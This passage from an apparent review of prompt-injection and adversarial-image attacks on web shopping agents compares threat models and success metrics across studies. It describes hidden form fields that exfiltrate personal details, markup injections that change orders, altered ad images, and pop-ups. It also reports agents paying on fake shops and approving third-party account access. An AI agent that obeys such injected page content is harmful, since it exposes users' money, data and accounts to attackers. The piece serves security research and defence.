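| Llama 3.2 | 9.4% | 8.6% | 7.9% |
| Phi-4 | 14.6% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8.4% | 16.0% | 27.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 8.9% | 6.0% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.4% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.2% | 5.5% | 12.3% |

On GPT-5.4, an altered image that took an hour to compute was a weaker attack than typing the request into the ad. The gap is only about eight tasks out of 163, so it could be due to chance. But across all six models, MIRAGE averaged 10.5% and the two kinds of text averaged 8.9% and 9.7%, so the altered image had almost no advantage when the attacker had no access to the model.

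An altered image would still be harder for a reviewer to spot than a written command, which could make it worth using even if it succeeded no more often. But an ad server might weaken the attack further by recompressing the image.

The pictures in the transfer tests were still made using the exact request and screenshot. An advertiser who lacked the model and also had to guess the request and screenshot would presumably do worse than 8% to 15%. But Dai and colleagues didn't try to make their pictures transfer, and they suggest that adding CLIP to the calculation could help. It helped Wu and colleagues, who got GPT-4V to write a caption matching the false description 71% of the time with four versions of CLIP, and at most 31% of the time with any single version.

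### Changing what the model sees

Newer research on closed models reports much higher transfer rates, but for a different task. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) altered pictures so that a model would mistake one image for another. On 1,000 image pairs, the attack succeeded an average of 66.7% of the time across five commercial models (Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and three versions of GPT-5.6), compared with about 45% for the strongest earlier method. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7, so newer models are not necessarily harder to fool in this way.

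These studies didn't test web agents. Making a model mistake a panda for a dog is easier than making an agent click a particular button, because the altered picture is the model's main input and any description of a dog will do. On a web page, the picture is a small part of the input, and the attacker needs one exact command. Wu and colleagues' results suggest how much less often the attack works on an agent. The same kind of altered photo misled GPT-4o in 38% of captions but achieved the seller's goal in only 10% of tasks when the agent worked from the screenshot.

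For some purchases, though, changing what the model sees could be enough. If a user asks for a red kettle, a seller of white kettles only needs the agent to see them as red. Wu and colleagues included false colours among their targets. The seller could make the altered picture with open models, without knowing the page's layout or which agent will visit, and test it on commercial AI products before uploading it. A listing that says "white" would weaken the attack, but the seller also writes the listing and could leave the colour out.

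## Attacks that assume wider control of the page

A seller who alters a product photo controls only that photo. Researchers have also published attacks in which the attacker can add form fields, hide text in the markup, put pop-ups in any free space or recolour the whole page. Four of these attacks, from 2024 and 2025, had success rates between 70% and almost 100% on the models of the time. Later studies often compare them with attacks from an ad slot. The meaning of these comparisons depends on how much of each attack's success came from the extra control.

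### Hidden form fields

*EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a tampered page could make an agent hand over personal details. Suppose an agent is entering the recipient's name at a checkout. The attacker adds a completely transparent copy of the name field, with an accessibility label that marks it as the right place to enter the name. An agent that reads the markup finds two fields and may fill in the wrong one. Once the typing has stopped for a second, a script sends the name to the attacker and deletes the copy, and the agent carries on with its task.

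The attacker doesn't need to know the user's request, but must be able to insert markup and a script beside the site's own form. Liao and colleagues name two possible attackers, a dishonest developer who works on the site and someone who has planted malicious code in a library that honest developers use. An advertiser whose banner sits in a cross-origin frame could not insert markup or a script beside the form.

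The researchers tested the attack with SeeAct on 177 steps from Mind2Web in which the agent had to enter personal details. An agent running on GPT-4V typed the details into the hidden field in up to 70% of steps. Getting the user's entire request was much harder. SeeAct first decides what to do from a screenshot, where a transparent field does not appear, so the attack never obtained the full request this way. When the researchers made the instruction faintly visible, at 20% opacity, GPT-4V gave away the full request in up to 16% of steps.

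The 16% is arguably the more important result. A script on the checkout page could read the name from the real field as the agent typed it, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that older attacks can do this. The full request, by contrast, exists only in the agent's instructions, so the attacker needs the agent to reveal it.

### Hidden text that changes an order

*AdvAgent* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) also hides text in a page's markup, but to change what the agent types into the site's real fields. In one example, the user asks for Microsoft shares and the agent enters NVIDIA. The text sits in an attribute such as an accessibility label, so the page looks the same to a person.

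The attacker can't see inside the agent's model but can test injections on it. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten candidate injections for each training task, recorded which ones fooled the agent, and used the successes and failures to train a smaller model to write better ones. On finance, medical, housing and cooking sites, the smaller model's injections succeeded 97.5% of the time against SeeAct with GPT-4V and 99.8% with Gemini 1.5.

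Xu and colleagues call their threat model "highly realistic in real-world scenarios" and give the same examples of a dishonest developer and a contaminated library. Such attackers exist, but a dishonest developer at a share-trading site could write a script that changes the order without having to fool the agent.

People with less access could carry out only part of the attack. A marketplace seller who can write a photo's alt text can hide words there, but not beside the box where the agent is about to type. Position affected how often the injections worked. When Xu and colleagues moved injections that had already worked from after the agent's chosen element to before it, 71% still worked overall, but only 26% did on finance sites.

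### Pop-ups in any free space

In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) gave the attacker control over the agent's observation instead of the page. Their software looked for enough free space in each screenshot, drew a pop-up there and, for agents that read the accessibility tree, added matching text to it. The pop-up contained a short summary of the user's request, instructions on exactly where to click, and an OK button. Across five models and two benchmarks, agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps in which it appeared.

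The researchers compare this attacker to someone who buys an ad slot, uses cross-site scripting or emails a clickable image. Cross-site scripting is the closest match, because the attacker's script could place a pop-up anywhere on the page. An advertiser can't place an ad in whatever free space it chooses, and doesn't know the user's exact request or the number the agent's software will assign to the ad.

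None of these attackers could edit the screenshot, because the agent's own software takes it. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting prompt injections, therefore recreates the pop-ups in the page's source code. Its attacker can edit the site's page, which is also more control than an advertiser would have.

### Pixel changes across the whole page

In *EnvInjection*, Wang, Bloch and colleagues (2025) also criticise earlier attacks for editing screenshots. Their attack, later renamed WebInject, requires an attacker who owns the site or has broken into it. The attacker adds code that slightly changes the page's pixels after the browser has drawn them, and chooses those changes with the kind of gradient calculation that can turn a product photo into an attack.

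Monitors make this harder because each type adjusts colours in its own way, so a pixel's value in the screenshot can differ from the value the browser drew. According to Wang, Bloch and colleagues, an attack that ignores this difference fails completely. They trained a neural network to imitate each monitor's adjustment and calculated the pixel changes through that network.

The attacker also needs the weights of the agent's model and a list of likely requests and monitors. The attacker doesn't need the agent's real history, because the researchers used random sequences of actions instead. Against Gemma 3, an open model, the attack succeeded at a rate 91 percentage points higher than the best earlier attack they tested did, so its success rate must have been at least 91%.

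*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* likewise describes WebInject as an attack that requires control of the entire rendered page. SecureWebArena, a benchmark that tests agents against injected instructions, also assumes wide control because its attacker can change a page's markup, styling and scripts. An agent's SecureWebArena score is therefore most relevant to sites that an attacker owns or has taken over.

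### Later tests with a weaker attacker

Two later studies retested some of these attacks to compare them with their own, and found much lower success rates. When Dai and colleagues tested MIRAGE, the attack that alters an ad's picture, they found that EIA hijacked both stages of SeeAct in 2.5% to 5.5% of tasks and pop-ups did so in 3.7% to 9.8%. In *AdInject*, the study of visible text ads, two wordings from the pop-up research got clicks in 1.4% to 20.8% of runs.

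Both studies changed several things besides the attacker's control of the page, so we can't conclude from them that these attacks fail once the attacker loses that control.

Dai and colleagues left the hidden form field out of their version of EIA because their attacker wanted a click and didn't need the field. This left only visible text on the screenshot. The original attack depended on the agent confusing two nearly identical fields, so the new version tested something quite different.

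The studies also tested different models. EIA's 70% was for GPT-4V, while Dai and colleagues' rates were for four open models. In Liao and colleagues' tests, the best version of EIA succeeded against a small LLaVA model in only 16% of steps, even though the attacker had full control of the markup. Dai and colleagues recorded 2.5% with a similar LLaVA model. Much of the apparent drop from 70% may therefore be unrelated to how much of the page the attacker controlled.

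The pop-up result is even weaker evidence about control, because Dai and colleagues kept the original method of making the pop-ups. The attacker had lost little or no control, yet the success rate fell from at least 62% in every original test to below 10%. The new tests used different models and tasks, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent chose one particular button, whereas Zhang, Yu and Yang had counted any click on the pop-up. The success rate also varied with the agent's software. With the same Qwen model, pop-ups succeeded in 9.8% of tasks on SeeAct and 25.2% on OpenClaw, which chooses its action in a single stage.

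Dai and colleagues compared MIRAGE with WebInject, which kept its control of the whole screen. WebInject hijacked both stages of SeeAct in 17% to 75% of tasks, depending on the model, while MIRAGE did so in 70% to 97% from about a tenth of the screen. The attacks differ in much more than area, so this result doesn't show that controlling less of the screen is better. WebInject can change each pixel only slightly, while MIRAGE can redraw its picture more freely. WebInject's code was also unavailable, so Dai and colleagues wrote their own version, which may have been weaker than the original.

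### Why the pop-up wordings failed

*AdInject*'s results for the older pop-up wordings look more like a test of reduced control, because the attacker no longer edited the observation and the message appeared as an ad on the page. A fake virus warning got clicks in 20.8% of runs with GPT-4o and 1.4% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other wording, which included a guess at the user's request, got clicks in 4.2% of runs with GPT-4o and 3.2% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

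Zhang, Yu and Yang tested pop-ups with and without the user's real request while the attacker had full control over the observation. On VisualWebArena, GPT-4o clicked their standard pop-up, which contained the request, in 62.1% of steps. Even with the attacker's control unchanged, this fell to 1.1% when they replaced the request with a virus warning and to 8.0% when they replaced it with a guess at the request.

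The percentages in the two studies aren't directly comparable because *AdInject* counted the runs in which the agent ever clicked, while Zhang, Yu and Yang counted individual steps. These measures can differ widely. In one of the earlier tests, an agent clicked in 10.4% of steps but in 44% of tasks. *AdInject* also rewrote and lengthened the virus warning. It is therefore unclear how moving the message into an ad affected the attack's success.

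*AdInject*'s own messages did far better in the same setting, which suggests that the older ones did badly because of their wording. An attacker with little control over the page could still succeed by writing a better ad.

### Comparisons that change one factor

Some experiments reduced one of the attacker's advantages while keeping the model, tasks and goal mostly the same.

| What the attacker lost | Study and model | Success before | Success after |
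|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request, replaced by a guess | Zhang, Yu and Yang, GPT-4o | 62% | 8% |
| The number assigned to the pop-up, replaced by a request to click "here" | Zhang, Yu and Yang, GPT-4o | 62% | 58% |
| Half of the ad's area | *AdInject*, GPT-4o | 94% | 38% |
| A place just above the real form field, replaced by the bottom of the page | Liao and colleagues, GPT-4V | 70% | 4% |
| The chance to develop the attack on the agent's own model | Xu and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 | 99.8% | 18% |
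| Gradients from the agent's own model | Dai and colleagues, four open models | 70–97% | 8–15% |

Limiting what the attacker knows could reduce its success as much as limiting its space or position on the page. The pop-up attacker could still draw in any free space, but lost nearly all its success when it didn't know the user's request. MIRAGE's attacker lost most of its success without gradients from the agent's model, even with the same ad slot, request and screenshot.

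EIA's hidden field worked poorly at the bottom of the page, but at the very top it still succeeded in 44% of steps with GPT-4V. Banners often appear at the top of a page. A banner with code could contain a form, but the form's text would reach the agent only if the harness included the banner's frame.

The effect of size also varies between studies. When Zhang, Yu and Yang halved their pop-up, GPT-4o's click rate fell only from 62.1% to 60.0%. Small lettering may have mattered less because their agent, unlike *AdInject*'s, also received the message as text. But a screenshot-only agent in the same study still clicked the smaller pop-up in 87.4% of steps, so text can't be the whole explanation. The original pop-up may have been large enough to remain readable at half the size.

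Multiplying these losses together wouldn't give a reliable estimate of how an ordinary advertiser would do, because each experiment took away one advantage and left the attacker with others that an advertiser might not have. The six comparisons also come from five different kinds of attack.

### An experiment that would settle more

A better experiment would keep the agent, tasks and goal the same and remove the attacker's capabilities one at a time. Nobody appears to have done this for all of them. Iqbal's test of notes inside and outside a frame comes close for one capability, but he told the model to obey the notes.

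The experiment could use a copy of a shopping site and several hundred tasks that the agent normally completes. The attacker's goal should require the agent's help even if the attacker fully controls the page. Suppose the user tells the agent that the kettle is a wedding present. A script could not steal this fact, because it is not on the page and the agent has no reason to type it into the shop's forms. The attack would succeed if the fact reached the attacker's server. An attacker with full control could ask the agent for it on the shop's page, while an advertiser could first lure the agent to a landing page and ask there.

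The most powerful attacker would have six capabilities:

- changing the whole page
- supplying markup and code
- choosing where the message appears
- knowing the user's request
- having the model's weights
- testing attacks on the agent

Let *K* be the full set and *S* the success rate. Removing capability *i* from the most powerful attacker, and giving it to an attacker who has none of the six, produces two measures of its value:

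loss(*i*) = *S*(*K*) − *S*(*K* without *i*)

gain(*i*) = *S*(only *i*) − *S*(none)

Taking away an attacker's access to the live agent can have a very different effect from granting it. An attacker who has the model's weights can run a copy of the agent, so losing access to the live one would barely reduce their success. For an attacker without the weights, a few hundred trials on the live agent might make the difference between failure and success. Researchers who measured only the effect of removing access would wrongly conclude that testing on the live agent doesn't matter.

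This design needs 14 conditions, whereas testing every combination of the six capabilities would need 64. A weak attacker who can fill only one slot would still have some text or a picture in it, so *S*(none) need not be zero.

The researchers should also search for a new attack in each condition, with the same limits on time and attempts. Otherwise they would only measure how well an attack works under conditions its designer didn't expect. An advertiser who knows that the ad will appear at the bottom of the page would write it for that position. Stronger attackers should be free to reuse anything that worked for weaker ones. Without this rule, an unlucky search could make extra power look like a disadvantage, much as WebInject's whole-screen control seemed less effective than MIRAGE's small patch.

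With 200 tasks in each condition, the uncertainty in the difference between two success rates near 50% is about

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.10

or ten percentage points. This is enough to detect a fall like those in most rows of the table, but not the small one from 62% to 58%. Using the same tasks in every condition would probably narrow the uncertainty. The whole experiment would also need repeating on several models, since EIA's results show how much the choice of model can matter.

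### Reasons to assume a powerful attacker

Permissive threat models are useful for finding the worst case. Wang, Bloch and colleagues cite this as a reason for giving their attacker the model's weights. If a defence stopped every whole-page attack, developers would not need to worry about exactly what each advertiser can do.

Tests of particular attacks can't give that assurance, though. In Dai and colleagues' version of WebInject, the attacker controlled the whole screen but hijacked both stages of SeeAct in only 17% of tasks with Phi-4. MIRAGE succeeded in 97% of tasks on the same model from an ad slot, so a developer who took the WebInject result as the worst case would have badly underestimated the risk.

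An attacker may also learn what a threat model assumes is secret. Anyone can download an open model's weights, and a thief could steal a commercial model's. Security engineers have long preferred systems that stay safe even when the attacker knows how they work, because secrecy is hard to restore after a leak. The same reasoning applies to the user's request, which ad targeting may partly reveal.

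Sites can be compromised too. Both EIA and AdvAgent cite a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool, as evidence that attackers can contaminate widely used open-source software. The example shows that the general danger is real, but not how often it affects shops, since XZ Utils isn't a tool for building web pages. Many shops also load widgets as scripts, which gives the suppliers full control of the page without any break-in. And an agent may visit a site that an attacker has owned from the start.

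### Reasons to assume a limited attacker

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that most research on defences against altered inputs had studied abstract games with no connection to a specific security problem. It asks researchers to state what attackers want and what they can and can't do. In one of its examples, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could knock the sign down or cover it up, without needing to calculate a subtle pattern for it.

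The same objection applies to WebInject. An attacker who owns the page can rewrite it, and could hide text in the markup. Invisible pixel changes are more useful if the agent takes only screenshots and a person may be watching. Zhang, Yu and Yang point out that the attacker has little reason to hide anything if nobody is watching. WebInject's threat model therefore combines broad access to the page with a requirement that changes be invisible, and it suits a narrower range of situations than either assumption suggests on its own.

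Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) make a similar argument from practice in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. They write that real attackers mostly use simple tactics against machine learning systems, and that security teams have given little priority to the elaborate attacks in research papers. They want threat models to include the attacker's costs.

In Dai and colleagues' tests, their version of WebInject took about 50 minutes to prepare each attack, while a pop-up took about a second. WebInject succeeded against the first stage of SeeAct with LLaVA in 79.1% of tasks, and the pop-up succeeded in 29.4%. An attacker who can try thousands of pop-ups in the time it takes to compute one altered page might well accept the lower rate. The timings don't include getting access to the page, which for WebInject requires owning the site or breaking into it.

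Assuming a limited attacker is also more useful for estimating everyday risk. A site owner who sells ad slots wants to know what happens when a dishonest advertiser buys one, and EIA's 70% figure doesn't measure that. The risk from compromised sites depends on how often sites are compromised as well as on how agents behave there.

### When a limited attacker does more harm than expected

Under a constrained threat model, testing only a weak attack can make an agent look safer than it is. A low success rate is reassuring only if researchers have seriously tried to find a stronger attack. If *AdInject* had tested only the older pop-up wordings and not its own, its results would have suggested that ads rarely fool agents.

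Researchers may also leave out capabilities that real attackers have. *AdInject*, for example, ruled out practising on a popular agent. Xu and colleagues' results suggest how much practice can help. Their trained model succeeded against GPT-4V in 69.5% of cases when it had learned only from successful injections, and in 97.5% when it had also learned from failures. Xu and colleagues controlled the markup, so an advertiser who doesn't might gain less, but could use the same method to improve visible text.

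An attack that rarely succeeds can still cause a lot of harm when the ad reaches many agents. At a 2% success rate, it would succeed 2,000 times in 100,000 visits. Most experiments include only one ad, but an attacker could also buy several slots on the same page or keep showing ads throughout a task.

Finally, an advertiser's limits apply only until the agent clicks the ad. The advertiser controls its own landing page, so threat models like those of EIA and WebInject are realistic there. The agent would still have to believe that it should continue the user's task on that page. *AdInject* stopped at the click and acknowledges that it did not test how difficult the later steps would be.

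## What counts as a successful attack

*AdInject* (Wang et al.) counts a click on the ad as a success. Some researchers count an attack as successful once the model writes that it will follow an injected instruction, and others only once a card number reaches the attacker. All of them report an attack success rate, so a 90% rate in one study can represent less harm than a 5% rate in another.

### From a stated intention to a loss

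Suppose an advertiser with a banner on a kettle page wants the user's card number. The agent writes that it will follow the banner's link, clicks it, types the card number into a form on the advertiser's site and submits the form. An experimenter could record a success at any of these steps, but the user loses nothing until the agent enters the card number.

Some tests check only the model's reply. In one test in *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), the attack succeeds if a particular word appears in the response. This is an easy way to check whether a model obeys injected text, but printing the word does no harm. A web agent's written plan is closer to a real action, though the agent may not carry it out. With Llama 3.2, MIRAGE produced the intended plan in 95% of tasks, but achieved both the plan and control of the click in only 70%.

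The same researchers test agents that call software tools on AgentDojo, a benchmark where an attack succeeds when the agent calls a malicious function. Calling a function that transfers money directly causes the loss, but the effect of a click on a web page depends on what the button does.

The later outcomes also differ in how long they last. A user can often return a kettle bought from the wrong seller. A stolen card number is useful until the bank cancels the card, but the user can't take back a leaked home address. Giving an outside company's app access to an account may do no harm that day, but the company can still use that access after the agent has finished.

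A single success rate can cover several of these outcomes. In *When Bots Take the Bait*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested five agent frameworks running GPT-4o on pages with deceptions such as false urgency or a forged identity. The attacker wanted the agent to grant a permission, download a file, or give away personal or financial details. The attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time on average. That average counts agreeing to location tracking the same as submitting a bank card number.

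### Whether the click is the decisive step

An advertiser controls only the ad until the agent clicks it, and then controls the whole landing page, which it can rewrite after each visit. Guardio has studied how an AI browser's visible reasoning reveals what the browser treats as safe to click, and suggests that scammers could use the same information. But the click does not give the advertiser access to the user's account at another shop or to a card saved there.

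Wang and colleagues call the click the most critical step because it takes the agent to a page the attacker fully controls, where misleading it should be easier. But agents that clicked often still finished the user's task. Given the tree and a screenshot, GPT-4o clicked in 93.5% of runs and completed the task in 45.8%. Those rates add up to 139.3%, so at least 39.3% of runs must have included both.

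The test ad left the agent on the same page, so the agent could easily return to its task. An agent can also cause harm and still complete its task. For example, if it gives an advertiser a card number and then buys the right kettle, the user has little reason to check what else it did.

In a 2025 test, Comet bought a watch from a fake Walmart shop. According to Guardio's *Scamlexity*, the original report of the test, Comet paid with the card details saved in the browser in some runs, and in others it refused or asked the user to finish the checkout. Guardio gives no counts, so the test shows that Comet could make a purchase on an attacker's page but not how often it did.

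However, iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say* reports that other testers found Comet would fill a shopping basket but would not check out with payment details.

Guardio's shop test also didn't require the agent to click an ad. In its scenario, a person reaches the fake shop through a misleading ad, email or search result and then asks Comet to buy the watch, so Comet is following the user's instruction on a page the user opened. An agent that clicks the kettle banner arrives at a different shop from the one it was told to buy from. That might make it more suspicious, or it might treat the new site as part of the same task.

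In another of Guardio's tests, Comet clicked a link in a fake bank email, treated the phishing page as genuine, and asked the user to enter their login details. The click took Comet to a page the attacker controlled, but the attacker still needed the user to supply the password.

For a theft that takes place on the advertiser's page, the probability is

P(theft) = P(click) × P(theft | click)

The risk of theft through an ad is the chance that an agent clicks the ad multiplied by the chance that theft follows, so halving either one halves the risk. A high click rate is a good guide to harm only if theft usually follows a click, and neither *AdInject* nor Guardio measured how often it does. Some attacks don't need the advertiser's page, because the harmful button is on the shop's page or another legitimate site.

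### Starting an attack and finishing it

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) measured how often agents started an attacker's task and how often they finished it. The tests used working copies of the discussion forum Reddit and the code-hosting site GitLab. The attacker could write posts and comments, and report problems on GitLab, but could not change the layout, create pop-ups or edit other people's text. Someone who reviews a product on the kettle page has similar limits.

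In tests by Evtimov and colleagues, the user asked for something simple, such as upvoting a post. The attacker wanted a harmful action that the site allowed, such as changing the account's email address, deleting a project or making the attacker a project owner. They combined 21 attacker goals with two user requests on each site and two kinds of injection, which gave 84 tests per agent.

In the main tests, the attacker knew the user's request and presented the harmful action as a necessary step in fulfilling it. One kind of injection, meant for agents that don't remember earlier pages, put the attacker's instruction at the end of a link's address, in a part that the web server ignores. The agent could still read the instruction in the address of the next page, so the attacker could influence the agent on a page they did not control.

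A language model read each agent's reasoning and actions to judge whether the injection had diverted the agent. A rule-based check then determined whether the agent had achieved the attacker's goal on the site. The table shows results for five models from 2024 and early 2025.

| Model | Page input | Diverted from the user's task | Completed the attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | Tree | 85.7% | 16.7% |
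| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Screenshot | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Screenshot | 53.6% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | Tree and Set-of-Marks | 42.9% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | Tree | 34.5% | 2.4% |

Evtimov and colleagues call this gap "security through incompetence". To change an email address, the agent had to find the right field, type the new address and save it, but GPT-4o often clicked something irrelevant or went back to the user's task. The researchers expected more capable agents to finish more of these attacks.

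The result for o1 fits that explanation, but the rest of the evidence is mixed. GPT-4o completed 14% of ordinary tasks from the same two sites, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 2%. Yet Claude achieved five of the attacker's 84 goals and GPT-4o achieved three, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Newer models often resist these attacks from the start. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) reports that the original WASP attacks no longer succeed against recent models. Strengthened versions succeeded in 17% of tests against Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. Villa and Tan recorded only one successful WASP attack on their undefended agent, while their other attacks succeeded 85.5% of the time on average. A low success rate for the original WASP attacks is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe.

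The choice of criterion can also change a WASP score. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts any diversion as a success, to be cautious. For o1, this would mean a success rate of 86% instead of 17%. Counting diversions makes sense when testing a defence, because a diverted agent might do other damage, but it would greatly overstate how often attackers got what they wanted.

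*ceLLMate* (2025) describes a test in which a script carries out the attacker's actions directly, so the result does not depend on the agent's competence. This tests whether a defence would block those actions, but not how easily an agent would take them.

### Approving access that the user never requested

Some harmful actions take very little skill. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested agents built on Browser Use with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of a page about exporting billing data. A two-sentence note on the page claimed that the export was waiting for an access review and linked to it. The link opened another service's approval screen, where an outside company's app requested access to the user's account.

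When no defence was in place, the agents approved the request in all 53 runs. In a second scenario, the user asked the agent to complete any setup steps listed on a page. The attacker's note listed a webhook, a web address that would receive the account's billing events from then on. The agents registered it in all 20 runs. When Hossen replaced the notes with harmless ones, the agents sent no such request in any of 92 runs.

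The attacker wrote text on one page and did not need to bring the agent to a landing page the attacker controlled. The agent then acted as a confused deputy, using an honest service's real controls on the attacker's behalf. Once it had followed the link, it needed only one button to grant access, so the agent's incompetence was much less likely to protect the user than in WASP.

The 73 successes in 73 runs come from only two notes, which Hossen tested repeatedly on much the same pages. When Hossen separately tested less direct wording in small print, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved access in four of ten runs and GPT-5.4 in none of ten. The test service had no login or extra confirmation step, and it recorded approvals without giving the attacker any real access.

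An ordinary advertiser would struggle to copy Hossen's attack. Hossen's notes were in the body of a work page and closely matched the user's task, whereas a banner may sit in a frame that the harness leaves out of the agent's input. A comment in a shared document would be a better place for such a note.

Hossen tested a defence in another 70 attack runs, with the service checking each request against what the user had authorised. The agents sent the unauthorised request every time, and the service rejected every one. The attack success rate is therefore 100% if success means sending the request and 0% if it means completing the action.

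A blocked attack could still succeed later. In 49 of the 53 blocked runs involving access approval, the agent's final answer told the user to approve the access as a next step. A user who followed this advice would complete the attack after the experiment had recorded it as a failure.

Iqbal reports that 12.8% of attacks got through the planner in his protected agent, but none could do more than prompt a request for the user's consent. The harm would depend on how often users said yes.

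### Which outcome the attacker wants

An advertiser who pays per click normally loses money if the agent does nothing after clicking. A dishonest site selling the ad space might try to make agents click, because it can profit from the click itself. A rival company might also want agents to click an ad to use up a competitor's budget. *AdInject*'s click rate would fully measure success for either of these attackers, but the attacker in the study is the advertiser who buys the ad.

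The seller of a competing kettle wants the agent to complete a purchase that the user won't return. The seller may need many sales to make the ad worthwhile, so it has a reason to keep its advertising account in good standing. A thief wants the card number and may not care about losing the advertising account after a few successes. An attacker who wants access to a user's account needs an agent that is logged in to the right service, but could benefit from a single approval for a long time.

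### From click rates to expected harm

To compare these attackers, let *N* be the number of times an ad server sends an ad to a page that an agent is visiting. The expected number of successful attacks is

*N* × P(shown) × P(read) × P(clicked) × P(acted on)

Each probability assumes that the previous step has happened. "Shown" means the ad is in the part of the page that the agent views, and "read" means the harness passes the ad's content to the model. "Acted on" means the agent buys from the advertiser or gives away the card number. All values in this table are invented for illustration.

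| Assumption | Competing kettle seller | Card thief |
|---|---|---|
| Ad impressions to agents | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Shown | 50% | 50% |
| Read, if shown | 40% | 40% |
| Clicked, if read | 1% | 90% |
| Acted on, if clicked | 10% | 0.1% |
| Expected successes | 200 sales | 180 stolen cards |

The thief's click rate is 90 times the seller's, but the thief succeeds fewer times. Only 0.09% of the thief's ads that agents read lead to a theft, so treating the 90% click rate as the rate of harm would overstate the harm by a factor of 1,000. The expected 180 stolen cards would still be a serious problem.

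The seller's 1% click rate can also be profitable, though a small test could miss it. If each click costs 30p and each sale earns £10 before advertising costs, the seller pays £600 for 2,000 clicks and earns £2,000 from the 200 resulting sales. A researcher who tested the same ad in 100 independent runs would have a 37% chance of seeing no clicks.

At the same price, the thief would pay £54,000 for 180,000 clicks, or £300 for each stolen card. A high click rate is expensive for an attacker who pays per click and rarely succeeds afterwards. If the thief instead paid £2 per thousand impressions, the total would be £2,000, or about £11 per card.

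The least certain value is the chance that the agent acts after the click. Raising it from 0.1% to 1% would increase the expected thefts from 180 to 1,800. An experiment that puts the agent directly on the landing page could underestimate this chance, because agents that fall for the ad may also be more likely to fall for the next page. The thief may also not reach a million impressions, since the ad platform might suspend the account long before then.

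### What developers report for newer agents

The figures developers report depend on how many attempts they allow the attacker, as well as on which outcome they count. Anthropic publishes some of these figures in its system cards, the reports that accompany its new models. The table lists results from 2026 cards, as reported by VentureBeat for Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and by The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* for Opus 5. An adaptive attacker changes its attack in response to earlier results. Gray Swan is a security company that tests AI models.

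| Model | Setting | Attacker or test, and attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical computer use | One attempt | 17.8% without safeguards |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical computer use | 200 attempts | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding | Gray Swan's adaptive attacker, one attempt | 7.0% without safeguards, 2.1% with them |
| Opus 5 | Browser | 129 test scenarios | 0% |
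| Opus 5 | General injection test | Gray Swan's test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |

VentureBeat gives an attack success rate of about 31% for Opus 4.8 in a browser before safeguards. The 0% for Opus 5 suggests a large improvement, but safeguards may account for part of it. The risk could also still be above zero despite no successes in 129 scenarios. If each scenario were an independent trial with a 1% chance of success, researchers would see no successes 27% of the time.

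Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* also reports that no attack succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in an evaluation Anthropic created for the pilot of its browser extension, even without its additional detection systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes.

The smaller Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). But it did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a separate Gray Swan test, mostly in graphical computer use.

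The results for Opus 4.6 show why the number of attempts matters. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts would be 79%. The reported rate after 200 attempts was slightly lower than that, so some test cases were probably much harder to attack than others. The single-attempt rate is more relevant to an advertiser who can't practise on the agent, since one who can may find an injection that works and reuse it on every visit.

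A low overall success rate can also hide an attack that works reliably in one environment. In November 2025, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each test environment and reported the share of all attempts that succeeded. For Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, that share was 1.4%, or about 30 to 45 successes in roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. Those successes could all have come from one environment or been spread across many.

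Anthropic's 2025 test and Hossen's study both included Claude Haiku 4.5. Without additional safeguards, 12.0% of attempts succeeded in Anthropic's test, while Hossen's agents carried out the attacker's request in all 55 undefended runs. The two used different agent software and tasks. Anthropic's figure also includes attempts that failed while the attacker was searching for something that worked, whereas Hossen repeated notes that already worked, as an attacker would after finding one.

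## When steering a purchase is marketing and when it is an attack

A shopping agent has to read what sellers write. To find a 1.7-litre kettle for under £40, it compares titles, prices, descriptions and reviews. Every seller on the page would like to influence the result, and the ways of doing so range from ordinary marketing to fraud. Researchers disagree about which of these belong in a threat model, so an agent's reported attack success rate depends on which ones they count as attacks.

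### Three possible tests

Under one possible test, deception, a seller's content is an attack if it is false. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, studied how sales phrases affect AI shoppers, using only claims they treated as true. Under an authority test, content would be an attack if it makes the agent do something the user didn't ask for. Under an audience test, it would be an attack if it is aimed at the model and hidden from people.

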